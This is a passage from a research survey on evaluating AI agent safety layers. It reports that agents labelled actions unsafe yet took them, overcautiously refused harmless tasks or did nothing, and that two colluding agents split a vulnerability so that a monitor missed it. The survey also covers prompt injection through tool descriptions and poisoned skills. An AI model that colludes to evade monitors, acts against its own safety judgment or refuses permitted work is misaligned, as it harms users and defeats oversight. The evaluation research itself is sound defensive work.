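With software, a team can observe combinations that medical researchers have to make assumptions about. The team can save the proposals that the agent makes with the warning and submit them to a gate that hasn't received the warning. This measures the 50 in the table directly, and the reverse test measures the 40. The team has to save the full text of each proposal and any other input to the gate, because a label such as "unsafe" omits the details that make a case hard.

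The team can also give the warning to the agent and the gate separately in live runs. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) describes a similar idea in medicine, where researchers imagine a treatment as two components that they could give separately. Effects defined this way need no cross-world assumption. Separating the components of a text warning may take only a few lines of code, although a drug's two components may exist only in theory.

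A third option is to force the gate's verdict, as described earlier for BARBICAN. This gives controlled direct effects, with the verdict as the mediator. In the original case, the prompt layer prevents 300 successful attacks if the gate is forced to allow everything and none if it is forced to block everything. With the real gate, it prevents 30. Each number is correct for its own system, but subtracting a controlled direct effect from the total effect doesn't give an indirect effect. Subtracting 300 from 30, for example, gives −270.

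### Does a safety judgment govern the action?

Some prompt layers ask the model to judge whether an action is safe before taking it. These layers rely on the instruction affecting the judgment and the judgment affecting the action. *Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the judgment affects the action in three open-weight models.

Each scenario describes a task, some facts, a policy and the available tools. The model either labels a proposed tool call ALLOW or BLOCK, or chooses the next call itself. The main tests used 60 scenarios in which the call would work but the policy forbids it. Qwen3-32B labelled the call BLOCK but still preferred it when choosing the next call in 16 of the 60 scenarios. Mistral-Small-3.2-24B did so in 35 and Gemma3-27B in all 60.

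One explanation is that the model loses information about the danger when it moves from judging to acting. To test this, Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise forbidden calls from the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) while the model was judging. They then applied it to the activations while the model was choosing an action. Its AUC at the best layer was between 0.756 and 0.875, which means much of the information was still in the activations.

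Information can be present without affecting the choice, so they also intervened on the activations. From other scenarios, they calculated one change that pushes the model's judgment towards BLOCK and another that pushes its choice away from the forbidden call. They then put both steps into one sequence, in which the model passes a written "BLOCK" before choosing an action. They kept that word fixed and altered the activations just before it:

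| Model | Shift in judgment towards BLOCK | Resulting shift away from the forbidden call | Shift from intervening on the choice directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 4.17 | 0.0009 | 0.044 |
| Gemma3-27B | 18.73 | −0.0001 | 0.212 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 6.03 | 0.0013 | 0.094 |

(All figures are changes in log-probability scores. The judgment and action scores use different scales, so only the last two columns are directly comparable.)

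Changing the judgment had no detectable effect on the later choice beyond that of a random change of the same size. The intervals rule out more than a small extra effect, since even their upper ends are less than 7% of the shift produced by the direct intervention.

Because the written verdict stayed fixed, this is a controlled direct effect. It is evidence against a strong route from the internal judgment to the action that bypasses the written word, at least at the single position and layer tested in each model. The judgment could still affect the action through the word. When Chen and colleagues wrote "BLOCK" instead of "ALLOW" into the prompt, the choice shifted away from the forbidden call by 0.10 to 0.15.

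Another test on Mistral also suggests that the effect on the action runs through the written verdict. Chen and colleagues swapped the activations between permitted and forbidden versions of the same scenario and let the verdict change in response. It changed in only 10 of 120 swaps, and the action score moved by 0.135 in those cases but hardly at all in the rest. However, the two groups are defined by what happened after the swap, so the difference between them is not itself a causal effect.

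A model's ability to recognise an unsafe action is poor evidence that it will avoid one. A judge gate doesn't have this weakness, because code carries out its verdict. But the study scored the models' preferences and ran no actions. A shift of 0.15 raises the alternatives' score by about 16% relative to the forbidden call, which may or may not change the choice.

*SEAM* (2026) provides evidence from agents that took actions on websites. Several models wrote down the problem and then confirmed the action anyway in at least half of their harmful runs, and one did so in 81% to 87% of them at its default setting. For example, an agent booked an MRI scan after noting that it was dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker. These percentages also cover only harmful runs. They exclude runs in which the agent noticed the danger and stopped, so they don't show how often recognition prevents harm.

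### What happens after a refusal

The tests with saved proposals measure a gate's effect only on those proposals, but in a running agent, a refusal can also change what the agent proposes next. *SafeMCP* (2026) argues that logged runs are a fair test for a guard that can only stop a run, because stopping doesn't change the actions that came before. Many gates, however, let the agent continue after a refusal. In *AgentRewind* (2026), a blocked agent receives a message and has to work around the block. The guardrail in *OSGuard* (2026) gives the agent the reason for a refusal and lets it revise its proposal twice before the run ends.

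*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves that logs from an agent without a gate may not be enough to determine the effect of adding one. The proof compares two systems whose ungated runs look the same and whose judges are equally accurate. After a block, one system stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. No analysis of the ungated logs could distinguish the two systems, however many runs the logs contain.

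Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide the best measurements of this difference in *AGENT-RISK*. They ran agents on command-line tasks with no attacker and counted a run as harmful if the agent broke a sandbox rule, such as the ban on network access. A second model scored each call for risk, and a gate acted on calls above a threshold.

Replay worked well for a gate that ends the run. Replaying 1,000 logged runs predicted harm in 3.9% of them, and harm occurred in 3.0% of 1,000 live runs, a difference that could be due to chance. The prediction assumes that no harm occurs after the gate stops a run. The gate stopped 372 of the logged runs before any harm. If a tenth of those led to harm later, perhaps because someone finished the task by hand, the predicted rate would roughly double.

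Zhao and colleagues then tested two gates that refuse a call and let the agent try again. They had a log of 7,200 runs in which every call was allowed:

| Harmful runs | Gate 1 | Gate 2 (stricter) |
|---|---|---|
| Every call allowed | 34.5% | 34.5% |
| Log, treating a refusal as the end of the run | 24.5% | 10.0% |
| Log, removing only the refused calls | 31.1% | 19.0% |
| Log, plus reruns from the point of refusal | 27.9% | 15.8% |
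| Live gate | 28.8% | 16.5% |

Replaying the logged runs as if a refusal ended the run gave an estimated harm reduction of 10.0 percentage points for Gate 1 and 24.4 for Gate 2. In live runs the reductions were 5.7 and 17.9 points, so replay overstated Gate 1's effect by about three quarters and Gate 2's by about a third. Removing only the refused calls and keeping the rest of each logged run understated both effects.

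The log alone only narrowed the harm rate with Gate 2 to between 10.0% and 45.1%. The rate would be 10.0% if the agent gave up after a refusal, and 45.1% if it broke a rule whenever it got another step. The upper bound is higher than the rate with no gate, so the log wasn't enough to establish that the gate reduced harm.

Reruns solved most of this problem. Zhao and colleagues had saved a copy of the sandbox before every risky call. They restored each copy, told the agent that the gate had refused the call, and let the agent continue. The reruns gave results within a percentage point of the live ones and used 15% as many agent calls as testing both gates live, not counting the calls in the original log. The rerun results were slightly too low in all four comparisons of this kind, which suggests a small remaining bias. The evidence covers honest agents built on one family of open-weight models,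 and an attacker who plans for refusals could make the gap larger.

Ray tested the same 389 tasks under attack, with and without a gate. For one gate, 29 attacks succeeded only without it and 22 succeeded only with it, a net reduction of 7. Replaying the ungated runs could not have revealed the 22, because those attacks failed without the gate. For a stricter gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without it and 5 only with it, but in a larger set of runs it blocked 78% of calls and cut task success from 25% to 18%.

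Ray treats the attacks that succeeded only with the gate as proof that blocking changes the agent's behaviour. Some of them could have succeeded because of ordinary variation between runs, which can be large. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) copied coding agents partway through a task and let some copies continue with the same model. With one model and server setup, at least 90% of these copies departed from the original run, even though the model was set to choose its most likely next word. Running each task twice without a gate would show how many of Ray's 22 attacks ordinary variation cannot explain.

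The share of violations a live gate blocks can also be a poor indicator of the final result. In *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025), a guardrail blocked 72% of policy-breaking proposals and had the agent try again, but the share of tasks completed within the policy rose only from 10.2% to 16.3%.

A prompt layer is the hardest to test by replay because it can change the agent's proposals from the first step. Even a sentence about another layer can change how often that layer intervenes. When Zhao and colleagues told the agent that a stopping gate was present, the gate stopped 181 of 400 runs, compared with 153 when they didn't mention it. Both conditions had 10 harmful runs.

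## Is the recorded outcome caused by the layer or by the evaluation?

A team can switch only one layer on and off and still record a difference caused by the evaluation. The test program also sets the order in which the agent sees its tools, applies some rule to runs that crash, and uses a rule or a model to label each run safe or unsafe. Each of these can change how many attacks count as successful.

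### A random seed that changes the verdict

Agent Security Bench (ASB) is a set of tests for agents that use tools. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) ran 400 ASB cases. Each case gives the agent two legitimate tools and one attacker's tool, whose description contains an injected instruction. The attack succeeds if the agent calls the attacker's tool.

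Two runs of Llama-3.1-8B with identical settings gave the same 400 verdicts. Changing only the hash seed, a random number that Python uses internally, changed 59 of them. The seed has nothing to do with the agent or the attack, but ASB stores the tool names in a Python set, whose order depends on the seed. The seed therefore determined where the attacker's tool appeared in the agent's list.

Across seven agents, changing the seed changed between 2.3% and 14.2% of verdicts on average, and 17% in the worst case. But attack success rates never moved by more than 5 percentage points, because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. The seed seems to have affected the verdict only through tool order, since the verdict never changed in the 5,439 comparisons where two seeds happened to produce the same order.

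Python picks a new seed each time a program starts unless someone sets it. A defended and an undefended run of ASB may therefore differ in tool order as well as in the defence.

Sorting the tool list makes the results repeatable but also changes them. ASB's attacker tools have capitalised names like "DiagnosisManipulation", while the legitimate tools have lower-case names with underscores. Standard sorting puts capitals first, so the attacker's tool comes first in a sorted list and last in a reverse-sorted one. Attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 48.2% of cases with the sorted list and 29.5% with the reverse-sorted list, a difference of almost 19 points. The success rate was also about 6.5 points higher with the sorted list for two other agents, and it differed by at most 2.5 points for the remaining four.

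Repeating the runs wouldn't reveal this problem. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) repeated part of its evaluation of one agent three times and found that the number of successes varied by at most one in 27 of 30 attack categories. This suggests that randomness in the agent's behaviour had little effect on the results in those categories, but a rerun keeps every choice written into the test program.

### The margin test

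Bounite and Iklassov call details such as the seed "content-free state" because they carry no information about the agent, attack or defence. Their margin test checks whether an effect is larger than any effect the measured changes in this state could produce.

Suppose a team runs N test cases on a defended agent and an undefended one, each at two seeds. Let I_D be the share of the defended agent's verdicts that change between seeds, and I_U the share for the undefended agent. One changed verdict moves an attack success rate by 1/N, so the two rates can move by at most I_D and I_U. If Δ is the defence's effect at the first seed and Δ′ its effect at the second, then

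|Δ − Δ′| ≤ I_D + I_U

The two sides are equal only if every changed verdict shifts the effect in the same direction. The sum on the right is the margin. An effect larger than the margin keeps its sign under any other state that changes no more verdicts than the second seed did. Bounite and Iklassov attribute an effect to the defence only if it exceeds the margin at both seeds.

ASB's "sandwich" defence is a prompt layer that repeats the user's task after every tool result. On Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced attack success by 4.5 points with one seed and 1.8 with the other. Changing the seed altered 59 of the undefended agent's verdicts and 44 of the defended agent's, so the margin was (59 + 44)/400, or 25.8 points. Both reductions were far too small to attribute to the defence, though its effect may not have been zero.

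They tested this defence and two other prompt layers, a warning around the task and delimiters that mark where the task begins and ends, on six agents. Five of the eighteen combinations passed:

| Defence and agent | Change in attack success at two seeds | Margin | Stopped attacks with no tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning, Mistral-Nemo-12B | −26.2 and −25.1 points | 6.2 | 69% |
| Warning, Llama-3.1-8B | −23.0 and −21.2 | 20.2 | 35% |
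| Warning, Qwen3.5-9B | −10.0 and −8.5 | 5.0 | 54% |
| Delimiters, Qwen3.5-9B | −8.2 and −8.5 | 5.2 | 58% |
| Delimiters, Qwen3-8B | +18.0 and +20.5 | 8.0 | Not applicable |

The test is very strict. The sandwich defence reduced attack success on Qwen3-32B by 18.5 and 16.0 points but still failed the test because both reductions were below the 21.0-point margin. The undefended agent's rate had varied by only 1.8 points across four seeds.

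Bounite and Iklassov defend this strictness by arguing that the people who run an evaluation can choose the state and may want a particular result. Some choices also push nearly every verdict they change in the same direction. Sorting the tools changed 93 of Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts, 84 of them in the attacker's favour.

Even so, the guarantee covers only states that change no more verdicts than the one the team tried. The warning's effect on Llama-3.1-8B passed narrowly. If the margin uses the two seeds that disagreed most on the undefended agent, it rises to 22.5 points and the effect no longer passes.

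### Averaging over random orders

A team that controls its own test can randomize the tool order and average the results. Bounite and Iklassov changed ASB so that a random key shuffles the tools separately for each case, and the same key always gives the same shuffle. With the key fixed, changing the hash seed no longer altered any verdict for the seven agents.

They then tested the sandwich defence on Llama-3.1-8B with eight new keys, using each key once with the defence and once without. The two runs for each key had the same tool order. Attack success was lower with the defence under all eight keys, by 4.8 points on average.

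If the defence did nothing, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative. Eight differences have 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns of signs, and only two, all negative and all positive, are as extreme as the result. This gives p = 2/256 = 0.008, or 0.016 after correcting for the two agents tested. On the other agent, Qwen3.5-9B, the average change was +0.3 points, which could easily be chance. The design and analysis were fixed before these runs, which makes the result more credible.

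The averaged test confirmed an effect on Llama-3.1-8B that the margin test did not attribute. The two results are compatible because the margin test allows for a state that pushes every changed verdict against the effect, while the averaged test estimates the effect over random orders, where such changes mostly cancel. Two keys disagreed on 13.6% of Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts. By Bounite and Iklassov's formula, this adds a standard deviation of about 1.3 points to the attack success rate from a single run, but about 0.5 to an average over eight keys.

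The averaged test is better for a team that can draw the orders itself and complete sixteen runs. The margin test is more useful when someone else chose the state or the team can't randomise it. Whichever test the team uses, random order isn't right for every deployment. If attackers can choose where their tool appears in the list, the team needs the attack success rate at the worst position.

Small effects are common in this field. ASB's original paper reported 39 effects of these three defences on thirteen other models, each from a single value with no seeds or repeats. In the later study, changing only the seed moved an agent's rate by up to 5 points, and 32 of the 39 effects were no larger than that.

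The order of evidence also affects judge gates. Bounite and Iklassov gave seven judges the same evidence about 98 proposed actions in different orders. Six judges changed their decision on 17% to 91% of the actions, and the seventh on 7%. Whoever submits a request to a gate may be able to choose the order. Asking the judge three times, with secret random orders, and acting only on a unanimous answer cut contradictory decisions to 2% or less. But this left 5% to 65% of actions undecided, which a person would have to review or the system would have to block.

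### Attacks that fail because the agent does nothing

An agent that calls no tools can't call the attacker's tool, so ASB counts the attack as failed. An effect that passes the margin test therefore doesn't show that the agent has become better at telling attacks from legitimate work.

Inaction explains much of the four attributed reductions. With the warning on, Mistral-Nemo-12B called a tool in 40.8% of cases, down from 94.6%. In 76 of the 110 attacks that the warning stopped at the first seed (69%), the agent called no tool and only wrote out plans. The warning may well have caused all of this reduction, but an operator who reads it as improved recognition of attacks won't expect the agent to stop doing its job. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same warning cut the share of legitimate tasks completed from 50.5% to 17.0%.

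One way to exclude inaction is to count only the cases in which the agent called a tool. Among those, attack success on Mistral-Nemo-12B fell from 32.8% to 11.9% with the warning, while attack success on Qwen3.5-9B was roughly the same without delimiters (24.5%) as with them (26.0%). This suggests that the warning did more than stop the agent from acting and that the delimiters did not. The evidence is not conclusive, because each defence also changed which cases were compared, just as a prompt layer changes which proposals reach a gate.

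Delimiters had the opposite effect on Qwen3-8B. The agent called a tool in 82.5% of cases instead of 50.2%, and attack success rose by 18 points.

*Harness Matters* (2026) deals with inaction by pairing each attack with a second task that tests whether the web agent can carry out the same kind of interaction. A failed attack counts as a success for the defence only if the agent completes the paired task, and otherwise as a capability failure. A team applying this to a layer should run the paired task with the layer on, since the layer itself may make the agent incapable.

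Most papers don't report enough to check whether the agent simply did nothing. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that 66 of 86 papers reported attack success or a similar measure as their main result, and only 19 of those also reported utility under the same attack.

An attack can also fail because it never reaches the agent. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) audited a benchmark whose software had silently failed to deliver 39 of its 43 attacks but still counted them as trials. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) avoids this error by labelling a run inconclusive if the agent never encountered the attack and gave no security warning.

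Sometimes the defence prevents the test from running. With delimiters, Mistral-Nemo-12B's software rejected the message format in 64 to 71 of 400 cases, compared with 4 without them. ASB counted the rejected cases as failed attacks, and its attack success rate was almost the same with delimiters (30.0%) as without (30.5%). On the 320 cases that reached the model in every run, attack success was 35.6% with delimiters and 30.3% without. It is better to treat the rejected cases as missing and calculate bounds like those for Singh and Srinivasa's unscored runs.

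### When the scorer's errors differ between arms

So far, the recorded verdicts have at least been correct about what the agent did. A scoring judge may get this wrong, and its errors may depend on whether the layer is on.

Suppose a layer has no effect, and 20% of runs are harmful with or without it. The scorer never labels a safe run as harmful. It misses 10% of the harmful runs when the layer is off and 50% when it is on:

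Layer off: 20% × 0.9 = 18% recorded as harmful

Layer on: 20% × 0.5 = 10% recorded as harmful

The 8-point reduction measured in the evaluation isn't real. Running 10,000 cases in each arm would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

A prompt layer could plausibly change the recorded outcome without preventing the harmful action. If the layer makes the agent write more warnings, a scoring judge might be more lenient about a run in which the agent warned the user and then took the harmful action anyway.

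In general, if h is the true share of harmful runs, s the share of these that the scorer catches, and f the share of safe runs that it wrongly calls harmful, then

recorded rate = h × s + (1 − h) × f

If s and f are the same in both arms, the recorded effect is the true effect multiplied by s − f. For example, a scorer that catches 90% of harmful runs (s) and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones (f) would record a true reduction of 10 percentage points as 8. The direction stays correct as long as s is greater than f. If the scorer's accuracy differs between the arms, the recorded effect can have the wrong sign. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) makes the same distinction between equal and unequal accuracy for tests of changes to software products.

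A judge's overall accuracy doesn't show whether its errors have created a difference between two systems. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each system and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The judge still records attack success rates of 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. On the first, it catches 76% of the successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of the failed ones as successful, compared with 90% and 30% on the second.

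If a team knows s and f, it can reverse the formula:

h = (recorded rate − f) / (s − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction of this kind, using error rates estimated from human-labelled cases. In the hypothetical example, the correction gives 18%/0.9 = 20% and 10%/0.5 = 20%, so the false effect disappears.

People need to label runs from both arms for this to work. If the team estimates s only with the layer off and uses 0.9 for both arms, the corrected rates are 20% and 11%, and the false effect grows to 9 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparisons between models are fragile because the assumptions behind a correction may hold for one model and not another.

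Estimating s precisely also requires labelling many runs. If the team estimates s = 0.5 from 50 harmful runs, the 95% interval is about 0.36 to 0.64, so the corrected rate of 20% could be from 16% to 28%. If 20% of runs are harmful, the team would have to label about 250 runs in that arm to find 50 harmful ones, including runs the scorer called safe.

### Three scoring judges on the same runs

Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSkillRisk*, provide some evidence about how much the choice of judge matters. They tested agents on 263 risky "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that people share online. The main scoring judge was GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, working as an agent that could open the files and logs from each run. They then had two other models judge the same runs by four of the tested models, on the 124 tasks where the danger depended on context. The judges recorded these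 attack success rates:

| Scoring judge | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GLM 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 37.1% | 28.2% | 41.1% | 33.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.9% | 25.8% | 38.7% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.5% | 21.8% | 33.1% | 21.8% |

Claude Haiku agreed with the main judge on whether a run was dangerous 89.0% of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash agreed 78.5% of the time. Liu and colleagues describe the judges' rankings of the models as broadly consistent, which is fair for the largest differences. But GPT-5.4 looks 4 points safer than Gemini 3.1 Pro under the main judge and 6 points more dangerous under Gemini 3 Flash. The judges read the same runs, so luck in the agents' behaviour can't explain the reversal.

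The judges' disagreement also varied by tested model. Replacing the main judge with Gemini 3 Flash raised GPT-5.4's rate by 2.4 points and lowered GLM 5.1's by 11.3. If a test of a layer used runs from these two models as its arms, a difference this large could easily create or hide an effect.

Liu and colleagues reviewed the disagreements by hand and found causes for them. Gemini 3 Flash opened no files in 64.5% of its completed judgments, so it often relied only on the instructions and the task description. Claude Haiku tended to excuse harmful attempts that had failed, although the instructions told it to count them. These findings support the choice of GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini as the judge, but agreement with that judge doesn't establish accuracy, and Liu and colleagues don't report its error rate against human labels. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini was also one of the agents they tested, so it judged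 its own runs.

They also tested a prompt layer, a "guard skill" that warns the agent about risky skills. With the guard loaded in advance, Claude Haiku 4.5's attack success rate fell from 20.5% to 7.2%, and the share of runs in which it warned about the danger rose from 47.9% to 89.0%. The guard probably reduced harm, but the comparison of judges used only runs without it, so that comparison can't show whether the extra warnings changed the scoring judge's errors. With the guard loaded, the agent also refused 60% of 40 harmless tasks, so part of the reduction may come from the agent not acting.

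### The same model as gate and scorer

The problem is worse if one model serves as both judge gate and scoring judge. The harmful actions that get past the gate are the ones the model classified as safe, and the same model then labels them as harmful or safe for scoring.

Imagine 100 harmful proposals, all of which succeed without a gate. Gates A and B each miss 20, so they are equally good. The scorer uses the same model as gate A and misses the same 20 proposals. Its errors are independent of gate B's, so it recognises 80% of the harm that gets past B:

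| | True successful attacks | Recorded successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 100 | 80 |
| Gate A | 20 | 0 |
| Gate B | 20 | 16 |

Gate A appears perfect. Its recorded effect of 80 attacks happens to be correct, because the scorer misses the same 20 proposals in both arms, but the scorer records none of the remaining harm. Gate B's recorded effect of 64 is smaller than its true effect, so a team would choose gate A for no good reason.

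When one model is both gate and scorer, the two roles may overlap only partly, since the scorer usually reads more of the run than the gate did. Using a different model for scoring helps but may not be enough, because in Yang's study even judges from different companies often missed the same actions. Shaw avoided the problem by using a language model as the gate and scoring with a fixed rule about the details of tool calls.

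### What files and receipts can settle

Fixed checks of files, accounts and test servers, like those in *AgentDojo* and in Singh and Srinivasa's experiments, don't need a judge to score the outcome, so a persuasive explanation in the agent's reply can't influence the score.

A fixed check can still measure the wrong thing. The benchmark that Shaw audited recorded a success whenever the agent used a tool the attacker wanted it to use, even if the user's own task required the same tool. Shaw rescored 258 recorded attack runs by looking at what the agent had asked each tool to do, and the recorded attack success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%. This kind of error can also differ between arms. A runtime guard that blocked legitimate database queries would reduce the recorded attack success rate under the faulty rule, even if no attack had worked.

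State checks also miss harm that nobody anticipated, such as a leak through a channel the program doesn't monitor. Some outcomes also depend on the meaning of what the agent says. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) calculates financial losses and leaks from logs, but uses a language model to label when the agent recognised the attack and whether it claimed to have done something it hadn't. It checks the model's labels against human annotators' labels.

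The final state also does not show why an attack failed. An unchanged file looks the same whether the agent refused the attack, never read it, or tried to change the file and was stopped by the sandbox. Shaw's test software records every blocked call and which layer blocked it, so an evaluator can separate blocked attacks from those the agent never attempted.

The evaluator must also decide whether an attempt counts as harm. In *OpenSkillRisk*, an attempt counts even if the sandbox prevents the damage. In *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026), an attack succeeds only if its intended consequence occurs. A sandbox that blocks every attack without changing what the agent attempts would leave the recorded harm unchanged under the first rule but reduce it to zero under the second.

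## Do measured effects hold for other models and attackers?

Even a perfectly recorded effect comes from particular models, tasks and attacks. A team that reads about a monitor cutting attack success by 60 points probably runs a different model on different tasks and faces different attackers. It needs to know whether the monitor would have the same effect in its own setting.

Effect modification means that a layer's effect differs between settings, such as two models or two kinds of attack. It is calculated in the same way as an interaction between two layers, but with a feature of the setting in place of the second layer.

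Some effect modification is unavoidable when teams measure effects in percentage points. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defences against prompt injection, fixed attacks succeeded against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time. A layer could therefore lower that rate by at most 0.3 points, even if it might lower a weaker model's rate by 30. The small effect on Haiku would not mean the layer was faulty.

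### One compromised agent and two colluding ones

*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested defences for systems of several agents. In one benchmark, GPT-5.4 agents fix separate bugs in the same code repository. In some runs, one agent has secret instructions to insert a security vulnerability; in others, two agents each write half of the vulnerability. For example, the first agent moves file-handling code into a new function, leaves out a safety check, and adds a comment that the caller will do the check. The second agent then calls the function without checking.

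Two of the defences are judge gates. The monitor rates each message or tool call without seeing anything that came before, while the guardian also reads the agent's history. Another defence, called dual-LLM, has a model without tools summarise untrusted content before the agent reads it. Each attack success rate comes from the same 50 tasks:

| Defence | One compromised agent | Two colluding agents |
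|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 30% |
| System prompt | 64% | 40% |
| Monitor | 12% | 30% |
| Guardian | 12% | 34% |
| Dual-LLM | 48% | 24% |

The monitor reduced attack success by 60 points against one compromised agent but had no effect against two colluding ones. The 95% interval for the difference between these effects runs from 40 to 80 points. Estimating this difference directly is the right test for effect modification. Finding that one effect is statistically significant and the other isn't would be much weaker evidence, because the two effects could still be similar.

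The monitor may still be useful against collusion. Its effect there has an interval of 14 points either way, and a 14-point reduction would prevent almost half of the successful attacks.

Hagag and colleagues explain the difference by noting that each colluding agent's edits can look harmless on their own. Consistent with this, the monitor blocked almost nothing in the collusion runs. The guardian keeps a separate history for each agent, so it may never evaluate the two agents' edits together. The published attack-specific instructions for both gates cover injection and compromised agents but not collusion. A gate that reads both agents' edits and looks for vulnerabilities split between them might do better, so the finding applies to these two gates and not to monitoring in general.

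### What changing one thing at a time leaves open

Hagag and colleagues also argue that protection does not transfer in the other direction. A system prompt cut attack success from 36% to 7% when users asked a browser agent to do something harmful, but had no measurable effect on the compromised coding agent (72% to 64%).

This comparison is weaker than the one for the monitor. The browser agents used Qwen3-235B instead of GPT-5.4, and the tasks and prompt wording also differed. One scoring judge labelled the undefended browser runs and another labelled the defended ones. The results can't separate the effect of the kind of attack from the effects of these other differences, though a prompt encouraging refusal plausibly helps against a harmful user and not against an agent whose own instructions are harmful.

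The study covers about 90 conditions, and each experiment varies one dimension while holding the others fixed. This identifies the effect of each change in the setting where the researchers made it. It doesn't identify how most of the changes combine. For example, organising the browser agents as a "star", with one agent directing the others, raised Qwen's undefended attack success rate from 17% to 36%. The study tested the browser defences only in the star:

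| | System prompt off | System prompt on |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 17% | Not tested |
| Star | 36% | 7% |

The prompt removed 29 points in the star and couldn't have removed more than 17 from a single agent, so unless the difference is sampling error, its effect in points must depend on the arrangement. But the prompt might stop the same proportion of otherwise successful attacks in both arrangements, about four-fifths, or it might do nothing for a single agent. Only the missing result, for a single agent with the prompt, would settle this.

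Hagag and colleagues tentatively recommend combining defences with different blind spots. This is reasonable advice, but the study doesn't test combined defences either, so it doesn't show what a second defence adds to the first.

### Three defences on five models

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCanary*, tested three open-source runtime defences on five open-weight models, all running in the agent OpenClaw. The attacks included direct and indirect prompt injection, poisoned memories, poisoned skills and attacks spread over several sessions. A scoring judge rated the safety of each outcome from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or less counted as unsafe. Averaged over the kinds of attack, the shares of unsafe outcomes were:

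| Model | No defence | ClawKeeper | SecureClaw | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 36.1% | 33.8% | 35.7% | 37.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 47.2% | 48.9% | 52.5% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49.8% | 45.1% | 46.8% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 55.5% | 48.5% | 54.7% | 46.1% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 61.3% | 55.5% | 63.0% | 55.2% |

Shield seems to help both Qwen models and do nothing for GLM-5, while MiniMax-M2.5 looks less safe with every defence. A team choosing a defence from this table needs to know how much the figures vary between identical runs. Li and colleagues repeated the benchmark four times for GLM-5 and MiniMax-M2.5. From the variation they report, the difference between two of these averages would have a standard deviation of roughly 2.5 points for GLM-5 and 4.5 for MiniMax-M2.5, so none of the increases for these two models is clearly more than noise. Shield's reductions of about 10 points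 for the Qwen models are more likely to be real, but there are no repeated runs for those models.

Some changes are larger when the results are split by kind of attack. With Shield, unsafe outcomes for GLM-5 under direct injection rose from 14 to 20 of 46 tasks (30.4% to 43.5%). This rise of about 2.4 standard deviations would be notable if someone had predicted it, but one or two of the study's 90 such comparisons would differ this much by chance. Apparent differences between models can easily disappear, as two did when Leong repeated the tests of memory defences.

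The loss of utility is harder to attribute to chance. On 181 tasks with an indirect injection, Shield reduced GLM-5's unsafe outcomes from 17 to 9, but the agent completed the user's task 154 times instead of 174. An operator would have to decide whether preventing 8 unsafe outcomes is worth 20 more unfinished tasks. The answer also depends on how common attacks are in the deployment, since every task in this test contained one.

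The agent software also affects a model's score. Without any of the three defences, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 59.0 overall in OpenClaw and 43.8 in another agent, Hermes, while GLM-5 scored 62.3 and 71.7 (higher is better). Li and colleagues conclude that teams need to test a model in the agent they will use. The defences probably need testing there too, but the study tested them only in OpenClaw, so it can't show how their effects change between agents.

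### From a test to a deployment

Using a measured effect to predict the effect somewhere else is called transport. The simplest method divides attacks into kinds, measures the layer's effect on each, and weights the effects by how common each kind is in the deployment:

effect in deployment = w₁ × Δ₁ + w₂ × Δ₂ + …

where Δₖ is the effect on attacks of kind k and wₖ is the share of the deployment's attacks that are of that kind. If 80% of attacks involved one compromised agent and 20% involved a colluding pair, the effect of the *ORBIT* monitor would be 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 0 = 48 points. With the shares reversed, it would be 12.

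The calculation has three requirements. The team must know the shares, which it rarely does. The test must include every kind of attack that occurs in the deployment. The layer must also have the same effect on each kind of attack in the test as in the deployment. This requires that both use the same version of the layer and don't differ in other important ways, such as the model. Changing only the score at which the *ORBIT* monitor blocks an action, from 0.5 to 0.9, raised a compromised agent's success rate from 12% to 30%.

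New kinds of attack are the hardest problem, because weighting can't supply an effect nobody measured. For example, Yang's rule layer missed far more harmful actions in another team's set than in the two sets its developers had worked on.

A team that changes its model can sometimes reuse part of an earlier measurement of a layer's effect. If a block ends the attack, a layer's reduction in attack success is the share of attacks that would succeed without it, multiplied by the fraction of those that it stops. Suppose 40% of attacks succeed without a sandbox, and the sandbox stops 90% of those, a reduction of 36 percentage points. If only 5% succeed against a new model without the sandbox, and the sandbox still stops 90% of those, the reduction is 4.5 points. In that case, the team would need to measure only the new model's attack success rate without the sandbox.

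Applying a layer's measured effect to a new model works best when the layer's action doesn't depend on how the model behaves. A sandbox with no network access stops an upload whichever model attempts it. A judge gate is riskier because a new model may describe the same harmful action more persuasively. Even the sandbox's measured effect may change, because the new model may attempt a different mixture of attacks, including some that need no network.

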